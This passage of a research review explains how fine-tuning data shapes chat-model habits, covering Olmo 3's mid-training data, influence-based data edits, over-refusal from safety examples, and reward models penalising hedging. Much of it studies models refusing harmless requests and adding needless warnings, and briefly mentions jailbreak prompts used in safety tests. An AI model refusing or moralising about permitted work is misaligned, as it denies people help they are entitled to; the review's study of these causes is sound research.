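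One reader of Rosser and Lee's work combined the explanations, suggesting that SFT does bring out a character, but that the cues identifying it are scattered through the text in forms people can't interpret. Rosser and Lee thought hidden lessons of this kind were more often subtle differences in meaning, which a real expert on the subject could spot.

### Assistant text in the mid-training data

The idea that Olmo 3 already has a character before fine-tuning has a concrete basis in its mid-training data. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 100-billion-token mid-training mix includes about 1.45 million examples from Tulu 3, the older fine-tuning collection, which make up 1.1% of the tokens. Another 5% comes from Flan, a large set of tasks written as instructions with answers, and about 8% is worked reasoning, mostly generated by other models. Together, these sources make up roughly a seventh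 of the mix and resemble the data used in later training stages.

In this material, the developers used blank lines in place of the special markers that normally separate a user's turn from the assistant's. When they left the markers in, the base model inserted them into its own answers. A scoring program could no longer read those answers, and the model's score on school maths problems fell from 49% to 0. The mid-trained model therefore learned how assistants answer, but not the format that marks when to answer that way. SFT supplies that format, which may be enough to bring out many of the habits.

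The mid-training data probably also contained refusals, since Tulu 3's fine-tuning data includes safety prompts and Olmo 3's SFT stage reused them. But training on code didn't elicit refusals, so including some examples of a habit in mid-training is evidently not enough to make it part of the character that later training brings out. Both-sides framing suits many kinds of question, whereas refusing depends on the particular request, and perhaps the mid-trained model hadn't learned well which requests to refuse. Some base models from other developers do refuse selectively, so this may be specific to Olmo's data.

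Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on an intermediate mix with instructions and worked reasoning, and another on the mix without them, then compared the two on maths, code and question answering. Fine-tuning both models on coding problems and counting their caveats should directly test how much of the habit came from the assistant text.

### What the mid-trained model could do before SFT

Rosser and Lee looked for the habits in the mid-trained model. It often drifts off the question, so in one test they started its reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening for this model, and in another they counted only the answers that a judge considered usable. Both changes brought the results closer to the fine-tuned model's. The difference vanished for some habits but remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusing. The "Okay" opening didn't increase refusals.

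In a further test, they took answers from the published SFT model, cut each one off just before the habit appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the habits by itself, but it was much less likely to refuse or to validate feelings.

| Habit | Deleting flagged examples | Training on code alone | Mid-trained model, continuing a cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Reduced it | No increase | Much weaker than the SFT model |
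| Validating feelings | Little effect | Smaller increase than with all data | Much weaker than the SFT model |
| Bold text | Little effect | Smaller increase than with all data | Mostly present already |
| Both-sides framing | Little effect | Came back | Mostly present already |

The continuation test helps the mid-trained model, because the SFT model wrote the text before the cut and its reasoning may already have mentioned that the question had two sides. Continuing from there is easier than deciding to present both sides in the first place, just as finishing a refusal is easier than starting one. A positive result is therefore only moderate evidence that the habit existed before SFT. Negative results are more convincing for the same reason. If the mid-trained model seldom refused even with this help, SFT must have taught it something.

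Elicitation is the better explanation for both-sides framing, mainly because the coding result and the continuation test both support it. Refusal seems to have been taught. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because SFT seems to have taught it, yet deleting the suspect examples didn't remove it. The model may have learned it from the many warm, reassuring answers that never use the word "valid". Rosser and Lee reach much the same view of all three behaviours and say that confirming it would take more work.

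Their small training set-up probably favours eliciting existing habits over teaching new ones. A light adapter trained on 25,000 examples can strengthen a habit the model already has, but may not teach a new one as well as full SFT would. The full data would also contain about 4,500 examples with the phrase about valid feelings, instead of 50. So some habits that look only elicited in the small run could be partly taught in the real one.

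### Starting before mid-training

If mid-training formed the assistant character, a model that skipped it should depend more on its SFT examples. Rosser and Lee tested this with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. That model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and the "Okay" opening didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning as the mid-trained model had needed, it behaved as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same habits.

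Deletion then worked somewhat better on the two habits tested, both-sides framing and validating feelings. The improvement was clearest for validating feelings with 10% of the data removed. Relative to training on the full mixture, training on code alone also produced the habits more weakly than it had in the mid-trained model. Both results suggest that mid-training supplied part of the assistant character.

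Both results have other possible explanations. Models that scored lower for the habits often scored lower for acting as an assistant too, so some of the apparent success may be the same kind of failure as in the ethical-frameworks run. The longer training also gave each example more chance to affect the model, which could make deleting examples more effective regardless of what the model had learned before.

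Removing the flagged examples changed little, even in a model that had skipped mid-training. If mid-training were the only other source of both-sides framing, the effect should have been large, so the habit must have come partly from somewhere else. It may have come from pretraining, since the web contains both balanced essays and conversations with earlier chatbots, or from faint traces throughout the SFT answers. This experiment can't distinguish between the two.

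### Rewriting answers instead of deleting them

Deleting an example also deletes its prompt, so the model has to generalize from the remaining examples to answer prompts of that kind. This seems to be why dropping prompts failed in *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*. When the researchers dropped the 734 prompts that had an answer mentioning a date, related behaviour from the remaining answers filled the gap. Replacing the answers left no such gap because the prompts stayed in the training data.

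Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting marks from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. However, a reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did help. They also found bold text in 69% of the base model's answers when the prompt used a chat template, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if a template alone can produce that much bold text, the model's tendency to use it was largely there before SFT.

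Luo and colleagues compared deletion and rewriting more carefully, on a behaviour closer to caution. They studied abstention, or declining to give a definite answer to a question that has none or that rests on a false premise. In one training example that encourages it, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer explains that it can't provide one for a fictional character. They used EK-FAC to rank the SFT examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then changed 2.5% of the data in various ways and retrained the models.

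When Luo and colleagues deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, the effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Replacing the examples' answers with abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were considerably larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples. So the examples selected with EK-FAC were useful places to intervene, even though deleting them had little effect. Some of the examples that Rosser and Lee deleted without effect may also have been useful to rewrite.

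Part of the reason is the same as for swapping preference pairs. In the one-parameter model, deleting one of the five 10s lowers the average from 5 to 4.44, but changing it to a 0 lowers it to 4, nearly twice as far. A rewritten example also shows the model how to respond to that kind of prompt, which matters more if the model would otherwise fall back on an existing assistant character.

Luo and colleagues saw the same contrast for refusals of unsafe requests. That doesn't contradict the success of deletion in Olmo 3, because Luo and colleagues deleted a much smaller share of the data and chose it with EK-FAC, whereas Rosser and Lee got their best results with probes and the judge. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT resembled the finished products on most safety tests, including how often they refused harmless requests.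 This is another reason to work on the SFT answers, since later training seems to leave over-refusal roughly unchanged, at least in Gemini.

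## How safety examples teach models to refuse harmless requests

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave a base model three example refusals of harmful requests in its prompt, then asked, "How can I kill a Python process?" A programmer might ask this when software freezes, but the reply included the sentence "Killing a Python process is not something I can assist with." This over-refusal probably occurred because "kill" also appears in harmful requests. In chat models, the most obvious possible cause of over-refusal is the safety examples in the SFT data.

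### Over-refusal in 2023 and in 2026

In 2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* showed that developers could teach a model to refuse harmful requests by including a small share of refusals in its fine-tuning examples. According to a summary of the result by Lu, Xu and colleagues in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a share of about 5% was often enough for safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. The models also refused some harmless requests. XSTest, a benchmark also from 2023, measures this side effect with 250 handwritten harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

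The best current models over-refuse much less, at least on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives over-refusal rates for prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but are fine to answer:

| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
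| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models refused harmless requests more often with the system prompt. The prompt also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, so safety and over-refusal can rise together without retraining.

OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, though without giving a rate in its overview.

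Anthropic's figures leave out the separate classifiers it runs alongside its models, which also block some harmless requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5 in which refusals were far more common. In one index, an older model answered roughly 8% of the tasks in Fable 5's place, and another tester reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Those refusals probably come mostly from the classifiers, so they are weak evidence of what the model itself learned.

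The experiments that explain over-refusal used open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and much simpler safety training. These models therefore refuse harmless requests much more often, so the experiments are better evidence of how over-refusal arises than of how common it is now.

### A controlled test of the safety examples

Any fine-tuning might make a model more cautious, so a study needs a control to show that the safety examples are responsible. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) included one. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role play or similar tricks to get past a model's refusals, and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, then trained the model on about half of them, pairing each with one of the model's own safe answers.

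Training on the hardest half of the safety prompts cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 11.5% to 2.1%. But it also raised the refusal rate from 22% to 84% for harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, and from 4.5% to 32% for plain harmless prompts. Training on the same number of ordinary prompts raised the refusal rate only to 32% for the harmless jailbreak-style prompts and to 4.7% for the plain ones. The safety examples therefore caused most of the increase in refusals.

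The model had written all of those safe answers itself, so by Li and Liu's definition, the training only elicited refusals that it could already produce. Yet the model also began refusing requests that nobody had trained it to refuse.

### How a refusal spreads to similar prompts

Lu and colleagues explain the spread by looking at what a single training step does to other prompts. Let $x$ be a harmful training prompt, $y$ the refusal paired with it, and $x'$ some other prompt. For the first token of the answer to $x'$, the change in the model's log-probabilities $\log \pi$ after a small step is approximately

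$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. $G$ is the gradient of the error on the training example, and determines which tokens the step pushes up or down. $K$ describes how much changing the scores for $x$ also changes the scores for $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. $K$ is a product of gradients, like the influence function but without the correction for curvature. If the scores for the two prompts depend on the model's parameters in similar ways, $K$ is large, and training the model to start its reply to one prompt with "Sorry" makes it more likely to start its reply to the other the same way.

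Safety training can make a model often refuse a harmless question that resembles a harmful one, while hardly changing how often it refuses an unrelated question. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of refusing either question, which is a log-odds of −4.6, and safety training raises the log-odds of refusing harmful prompts by 6. If 20% of that increase carries over to the unrelated question, its log-odds rise by 1.2 and the chance of a refusal rises to 3%. If 70% carries over to the similar question, its log-odds rise by 4.2 and the chance rises to 40%.

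To measure the similarity, Lu and colleagues took 25 toxic prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F}{\lVert K(x', x') \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The toxic prompts and their look-alikes were highly similar, and stayed so throughout safety training. Since the similarity was already there in the base model, Lu and colleagues trace it to pretraining. On this account, the safety examples supply the refusal, and pretraining determines which other requests it reaches.

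The measure captures the size of one prompt's effect on another but not its direction, so a high value doesn't guarantee that both prompts move towards "Sorry". It also rates look-alikes as more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts are to each other, which similarity of meaning doesn't easily explain. Lu and colleagues suspect a flaw left over from pretraining, but the measure itself could be at fault.

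Lu and colleagues used the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* method to train three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with GPT-4o's refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smallest to about 75%, but all three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones.

During training, the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10% for ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form. That figure may be too high, because the list of refusal phrases includes "No," and "It is not recommended to", which can also begin a helpful answer or a warning.

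If similarity between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes spreads the refusals, reducing it before safety training should help. Lu and colleagues first trained each model to represent the two groups differently at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. This contrastive training pulls prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, most strongly where the model confuses them. The researchers then ran the usual safety training. For comparison, they trained another model on the same look-alikes as ordinary SFT examples with helpful answers.

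The look-alikes for training came from XSTest, so the table averages refusals over the other four benchmarks. It also gives the share of safe responses to toxic prompts.

| Base model | Look-alikes refused: usual training | Look-alikes added to SFT | Contrastive stage first | Safe responses: usual training | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 72% | 81% |
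| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 93% | 91% |

The contrastive stage roughly halved refusals of harmless prompts with little loss of safety, and the measured similarity between toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes also fell. This is better evidence for the account than the original similarity scores, though the stage also changes other things about a model. The two larger models gave somewhat worse answers after this stage. A judge model preferred their answers to those from usual training in only 46% of comparisons.

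These results also qualify Weng and colleagues' finding that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues found that internal features still don't reliably separate toxic prompts from harmless prompts that resemble them. A base model can evidently identify a bomb as dangerous and still be poor at identifying a question about killing a process as harmless.

### Refusal triggers

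A harmful training prompt contains plenty of harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse in response to any of it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues refusal triggers. In its example, a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The words "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video are both harmless, but the training example pairs them with a refusal.

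The researchers extracted the triggers with GPT-4o, which listed the harmless events in each harmful prompt and then wrote a harmless version that kept those events. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the harmless version, the researchers generated another.

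They also had GPT-4o write three further versions, each less like the original trigger than the one before. In the filing cabinet example, the last version is just a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office. If models learn to refuse in response to particular harmless cues, they should refuse less often as those cues disappear.

The test model was an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version that rarely refuses. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it with the loss

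$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{helpful answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example. At $\alpha = 1$ only the refusals count, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ the helpful answers carry most of the weight. The table shows how often the model refused each version:

| Version of the trigger | Before safety training | After, α = 1 | After, α = 0.2 |
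|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The α = 1 column is uninformative because a model trained only on refusals refuses almost everything. The last column fits the theory better. Rewording made almost no difference, so the model wasn't just matching exact phrases. Dropping details made refusals much rarer.

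Vaguer requests may also seem less suspicious in themselves, however. Llama 2, which Xue and colleagues also tested, refused 22% of the original triggers but only 3% of the vaguest versions before they trained it. An uncensored model would not show that difference before safety training, but might afterwards.

Xue and colleagues then compared the safety-trained Llama 2's activations on harmless test questions with its activations on the triggers. They measured the cosine similarity between activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the layers from the 15th onwards. Questions that the model refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than questions it answered, whether the researchers used the nearest five triggers or the nearest 20.

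This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it answers, may already include a tendency to refuse. The trained model refused most of the triggers, so any other question it was about to refuse would resemble them for that reason alone. Measuring the distances before safety training would have avoided the problem.

Xue and colleagues propose using the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless half of the training data. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection. The uncensored Llama refused 57% of general questions and 96% of school maths problems when trained with Alpaca, but 21% and 1% when trained with the triggers. Attacks using SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded 8.0% of the time with the triggers and 1.4% with Alpaca. Before safety training,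 the model had refused only 5% of the general questions, although Xue and colleagues say that their method brings refusals below the level before that training.

The Alpaca run was probably unusually bad, because Lu and colleagues also mixed refusals with Alpaca examples and their models kept their general abilities. A comparison within Xue and colleagues' own method is more convincing. When they built the helpful examples from triggers with one detail dropped, the model refused 55% of general questions instead of 21%. With several details dropped, it refused 60%. Helpful examples evidently work best when they are very close to the harmful ones, as both the trigger and spillover accounts predict.

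### The refusal statement and the rationale

Kim and Kim left the prompts alone and changed the answers. A typical safety answer has a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In a sample of 256 answers from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data, 222 had this form. Kim and Kim trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and had another model rewrite the safety answers to contain only the statement, only the rationale, or both. The table shows how often the trained models failed to answer harmless XSTest prompts properly:

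| Base model | Statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 29% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 35% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 25% | 50% |

Leaving out the statement reduced over-refusal in every model, including the large one. Length doesn't explain this, because models trained on rationales cut to a single sentence, about as long as the statements, still over-refused much less.

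Models trained on rationales alone still refused almost all harmful requests, but did so with a warning. When asked how to blow up a house, one model replied that this is "highly illegal and dangerous" and recommended professional help with any problems in the home, without saying that it couldn't help with the request.

The position of the statement matters too. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the statement from the start of the safety answers to the end cut failures on XSTest from 61% to 40%. This fits the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. With a statement at the start, the model had almost no uncertainty about its first token on harmful prompts, as if one token had a probability above 99%. It was also much more certain about its first token than the rationale-only model on XSTest's harmless prompts.

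Kim and Kim tested which words these early decisions depended on by blanking out one word of the prompt at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. For the model trained with statements, the word that mattered was the alarming one in 48 of 79 harmless XSTest prompts. For the rationale-only model, it was never the alarming word, and in 78 prompts it was one that carried the meaning of the request.

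#### A fixed opening without a refusal

The statement might cause over-refusal because it refuses or because its wording barely varies. Kim and Kim tested this by starting every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" Llama's failures rose from 29% to 56%, nearly as high as with a refusal statement. The other models also got worse, though Qwen's failures rose only from 35% to 46%. A polite, fixed opening is apparently enough to cause over-refusal, presumably because the model learns which prompts get that opening and then continues with the warning that always followed it in training.

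Repeated refusal wording can't fully explain the failures. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements lowered Llama's failures from 61% to 45%, still well above 29%, and made no difference in Gemma.

In a last experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only to the roughly 51 safety answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, such as "steal", and left the other answers as rationales. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. Adding the statement to the "steal" answers lowered the share of "steal" questions that Llama answered from 64% to 52%, and doing the same for "shoot" lowered its share from 88% to 72%.

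The effect isn't entirely specific to the chosen word. The share for "money" fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. Most of the fall therefore came from having refusal statements anywhere in the data. Still, in all four models, the share for each of the five words was lowest, or tied for lowest, when the refusal statements were paired with it. The differences are often only a few questions, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance.

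The content of the rationale also mattered. Explanations that named the act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", led to fewer failures than ones about "this kind of behavior". Llama's failure rate was 20% with the specific explanations and 34% with the general ones. A specific explanation seems to teach the model that the problem is the counterfeiting, not the money.

#### Over-refusal without any training

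Kim and Kim also repeated the main comparison without fine-tuning by putting the different kinds of safety answer into a version of the URIAL prompt. The Llama 3.1 8B base model failed on 48% of XSTest prompts when the examples contained statements and rationales, and on 19% when they contained only rationales. Three examples in a prompt were enough to produce both the over-refusal and most of the improvement. The base model must therefore already tend to extend refusals from harmful requests to similar harmless ones, as Lu and colleagues' explanation implies. Safety examples teach the model to refuse, but much of the confusion about when to refuse comes from pretraining.

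### What the remedies cost in safety

All four groups tested their remedies on a version of Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each study, the table compares the usual safety training with the changed version on one test of over-refusal and one of safety.

| Change to the training | Look-alikes refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues: triggers with helpful answers replace general examples | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
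| Lu and colleagues: contrastive stage before safety training | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Kim and Kim: rationale without refusal statement | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Gupta and colleagues: one jailbreak-style harmless example for each harmful one | 84% → 49% | 2.1% → 5.1% |

The four methods can't be ranked, because their starting points and tests differ too much and nobody has run them all on the same data. Lu and colleagues' method has the best figures here, but it adds a training stage and lowered the quality of answers. Removing the refusal statement is the simplest change, and whether it makes models less safe is less clear than it appears from the table. The rate stayed at 2% on a second set of harmful requests. The rationale-only model complied 20% of the time over four tests that included jailbreaks, compared with 21% for the model trained on both parts.

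Gupta and colleagues show this trade-off within one method. When they chose the harmful examples at random instead of taking the hardest, refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell further, to 30%, but 7.9% of jailbreaks succeeded. Xue and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied how closely the helpful examples matched the triggers. Developers can use these methods to choose a better balance, but there is little sign that they can reduce refusals of harmless requests without making the model less safe, except in Lu and colleagues' smallest model, where safety also improved.

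Adding helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones doesn't always have the same effect. Lu and colleagues added 250 such examples to 21,000 others, which did little for two of their three models, while Gupta and colleagues used as many harmless examples as harmful ones and saw a large improvement. The proportion of harmless examples and how closely they match the harmful ones probably both matter. Kim and Kim's remedy needs no extra prompts because it rewrites the existing answers. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting worked better than deletion.

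### Needless caveats in answers that comply

The same spillover could produce caveats. If training on a harmful prompt makes a warning more likely after similar prompts, a harmless question might get a full answer with an unnecessary warning. Removing refusal statements could make this more common, since the remaining safety answers consist almost entirely of warnings.

None of the four studies counts caveats in answers that comply. Xue and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but as an AI" and then gives good advice can count as a refusal. An and colleagues count such answers as compliant. The over-refusal rates in these studies therefore include different amounts of disclaiming.

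Kim and Kim come closest to measuring this. They scored answers with a lenient judge and a strict one, which also rejected answers that dodged the request or dwelt on risks and ethics. For the rationale-only Llama model, the lenient judge accepted 81% of answers on XSTest and 75% on a similar benchmark, while the strict judge accepted 71% and 60%. Human ratings were close to the strict judge's. So roughly 10 to 15% of the answers looked compliant but were too evasive or cautious to be useful.

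One such answer, to a question about shooting a goal in football, began with a disclaimer that an AI has no physical abilities and then gave tips. But the gap between the judges also includes vague answers and partial refusals, and Kim and Kim report it for only one model, so we can't tell from it whether safety training increased the number of caveats.

Their examples hint at how the two kinds of caution can replace each other. One question was how to fix a crack in a pipe, and both "crack" and "pipe" also have drug-related meanings. The model trained with refusal statements apologised for having no physical capabilities and suggested a plumber. The one trained with "Thank you for asking!" warned that pipes can be dangerous and also suggested a plumber. The rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty.

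Rationale-only training doesn't remove every needless reminder, though. Qwen's advice on how to smash a tennis ball ends with a note that players need other strokes. Qwen could have learned that habit from the ordinary training examples just as easily as from the safety examples. Comparing caveat rates with and without the safety examples would show which was responsible.

Some developers track a related fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses than Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaning answers that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone. In tests of coding requests, it also refused malicious ones more reliably and refused more harmless ones. These results are consistent with safety training spreading both refusals and moralising, but they come from separate tests, and the two models differ in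 many ways. A measure of tone can also miss needless caveats in friendly answers.

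## Expressions of uncertainty in web text, human ratings and reward models

Safety examples can explain why a chatbot warns about pipes, but not why it writes "perhaps" or "definitely" before the name of a capital city. Base models can learn these hedges and strengtheners from web text, where people use them constantly. But chat models express little doubt about facts, and most of the evidence suggests that preference tuning is the reason.

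### Who hedges on the web

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted how often twelve such phrases appear on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose posts are part of the Pile. The table gives their rates per million words.

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five hedges, including "I think" and "it could be" | 222 | 436 |
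| Seven strengtheners, including "I know" and "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| The same strengtheners without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

People hedge about twice as often in answers as in questions. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that strengtheners are more typical of questions, but that difference comes almost entirely from the phrase "I know". In a question, "I know" may only describe what the asker already understands, as in "I know how to sort a list, but...".

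Many of the other phrases don't express a degree of belief either. In the posts that Zhou and colleagues read closely, writers often used "I think" to soften a correction ("I think you meant to write...") and "I'm sure" to admit ignorance ("I'm sure it's a simple error"). The researchers also examined 100 uses of "100%". Writers had negated 44 of them, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

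These conventions might affect how a model responds to certainty in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues added 50 different phrases to trivia questions, such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's", and had GPT-3 continue from them. On average, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after a hedge and 40% after an expression of certainty. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which was right 82% and 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating web text, where people who express certainty are often asking a question rather than answering one.

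The counts only partly support this explanation. Most of the drop in accuracy came from phrases that presuppose the truth of what follows. "We realize it's" cut GPT-3's accuracy on capital cities to 14%, while many other phrases left it at 100%. "I know" is such a phrase, and it does appear more often in questions. But ordinary strengtheners such as "I'm sure" differ too little in frequency between questions and answers to explain much.

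Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could learn to hedge when it was likely to be wrong. They put about 50 sample answers in its prompt, with a hedge wherever GPT-3 had given the right answer a probability below 50%. On new questions, its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%. When the samples instead had strengtheners on likely answers, GPT-3's accuracy was about the same with and without one. Pretraining seems to have taught GPT-3 to use hedging words, but only weakly linked them to its own chance of being right.

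Hedging also differs between kinds of text. Ulmer and colleagues found that news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books use hedges and strengtheners at different rates, and also differ in their use of percentages. News articles mention 100% very often, partly in quotations from people who are absolutely certain. Books and Reddit comments use 50% much more than scientific papers do.

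They then asked six commercial models questions on various academic subjects, and ranked the phrases by how often the models used them. How a model expressed uncertainty changed with the subject. The rankings matched those from the four kinds of text moderately well, with a Kendall correlation between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of pairs of phrases, the one more common in the text was also more common in the answers. This fits the idea that models learn their hedging vocabulary in pretraining. But "may" and "could" are common in almost any English, and Ulmer and colleagues don't know whether the models had trained on these texts.

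The role-play experiment described in the introduction, in which models answered a boss or a monarch, also tested whether the hedges were any use to a reader. Ulmer and colleagues scored them with a measure called Yule's Y:

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{s_r h_w} - \sqrt{s_w h_r}}{\sqrt{s_r h_w} + \sqrt{s_w h_r}}.$$

Here $s_r$ and $s_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and $h_r$ and $h_w$ are the same counts for answers with a hedge. If 40 of 50 strengthened answers are right but only 20 of 50 hedged answers are, $Y$ is 0.42. A model that strengthens only right answers and hedges only wrong ones scores 1, and one that does the reverse scores −1. The models' scores ranged from −1 to 1, although the questions were the same in every role.

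Fine-tuning examples may shift the balance between hedges and strengtheners before preference tuning begins. Ulmer and colleagues sampled four instruction datasets and found more strengtheners than hedges in all but Tulu 3, but this result depends heavily on their word list. They count "will", "likely" and "should" as strengtheners, while Zhou and colleagues had counted "it should be" as a hedge.

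### The reversal after RLHF

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage of training at which models become overconfident. They gave models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, mostly with prompts that asked them to express certainty or uncertainty. GPT-3's base model and an SFT version both produced more hedges than strengtheners, while an RLHF version produced more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

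Only the GPT-3 comparison separates SFT from RLHF, because Llama 2's chat models had gone through both. The two comparisons also mostly measure which hedges or strengtheners a model chooses when asked for them. With a plain prompt, only about 5% of the chat models' answers contained either.

Across nine chat models from 2023, 20% of answers contained a strengthener (wording that makes an answer sound sure) and 14% contained a hedge. The strengthened answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. Hedges were therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but answers that sounded sure were still wrong almost half the time.

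To see why RLHF might have this effect, Zhou and colleagues scored similar phrases with an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project to build a free chatbot. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The Bradley-Terry formula from the study of Olmo 3's values also converts the difference between two reward scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other, as *RewardUQ* (2026) explains.

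| Comparison | Gap in score | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement against hedge | 5.88 | 99.7% |
| Plain statement against strengthener | 3.21 | 96.1% |
| Strengthener against hedge | 2.67 | 93.5% |

This assumes that one point of reward equals one unit of log-odds, as in the formula. If a point equalled half a unit, the 99.7% would be 95%.

A gap of 5.88 could nearly eliminate hedging. Under Li and Liu's formula with β = 1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedge by about 360. A model that initially hedged one answer in five would then hedge about one in 1,400.

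The effect on real answers was probably much smaller, because Zhou and colleagues scored only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model on complete answers. The model preferred the plain version of a correct answer to a hedged version 49% to 79% of the time, depending on the questions and on whether it could otherwise identify the correct answer. These rates still mostly show a bias against hedging, but they are far below 99.7%.

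### Ratings by people

Zhou and colleagues also examined four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, so raters showed no general preference for them.

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

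These differences are small. If "9% less often" means 45.5% against 54.5%, it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The counts also don't establish that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Hedged answers are wrong more often, at least when models write them, so a rater who preferred correct answers would choose fewer of them. A fairer test would show people the same answer with and without the hedge.

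### Newer reward models

Fein and colleagues ran that kind of test on reward models. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", followed by the same answer, on four sets of maths, reasoning and knowledge questions. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, they argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four versions like this:

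$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

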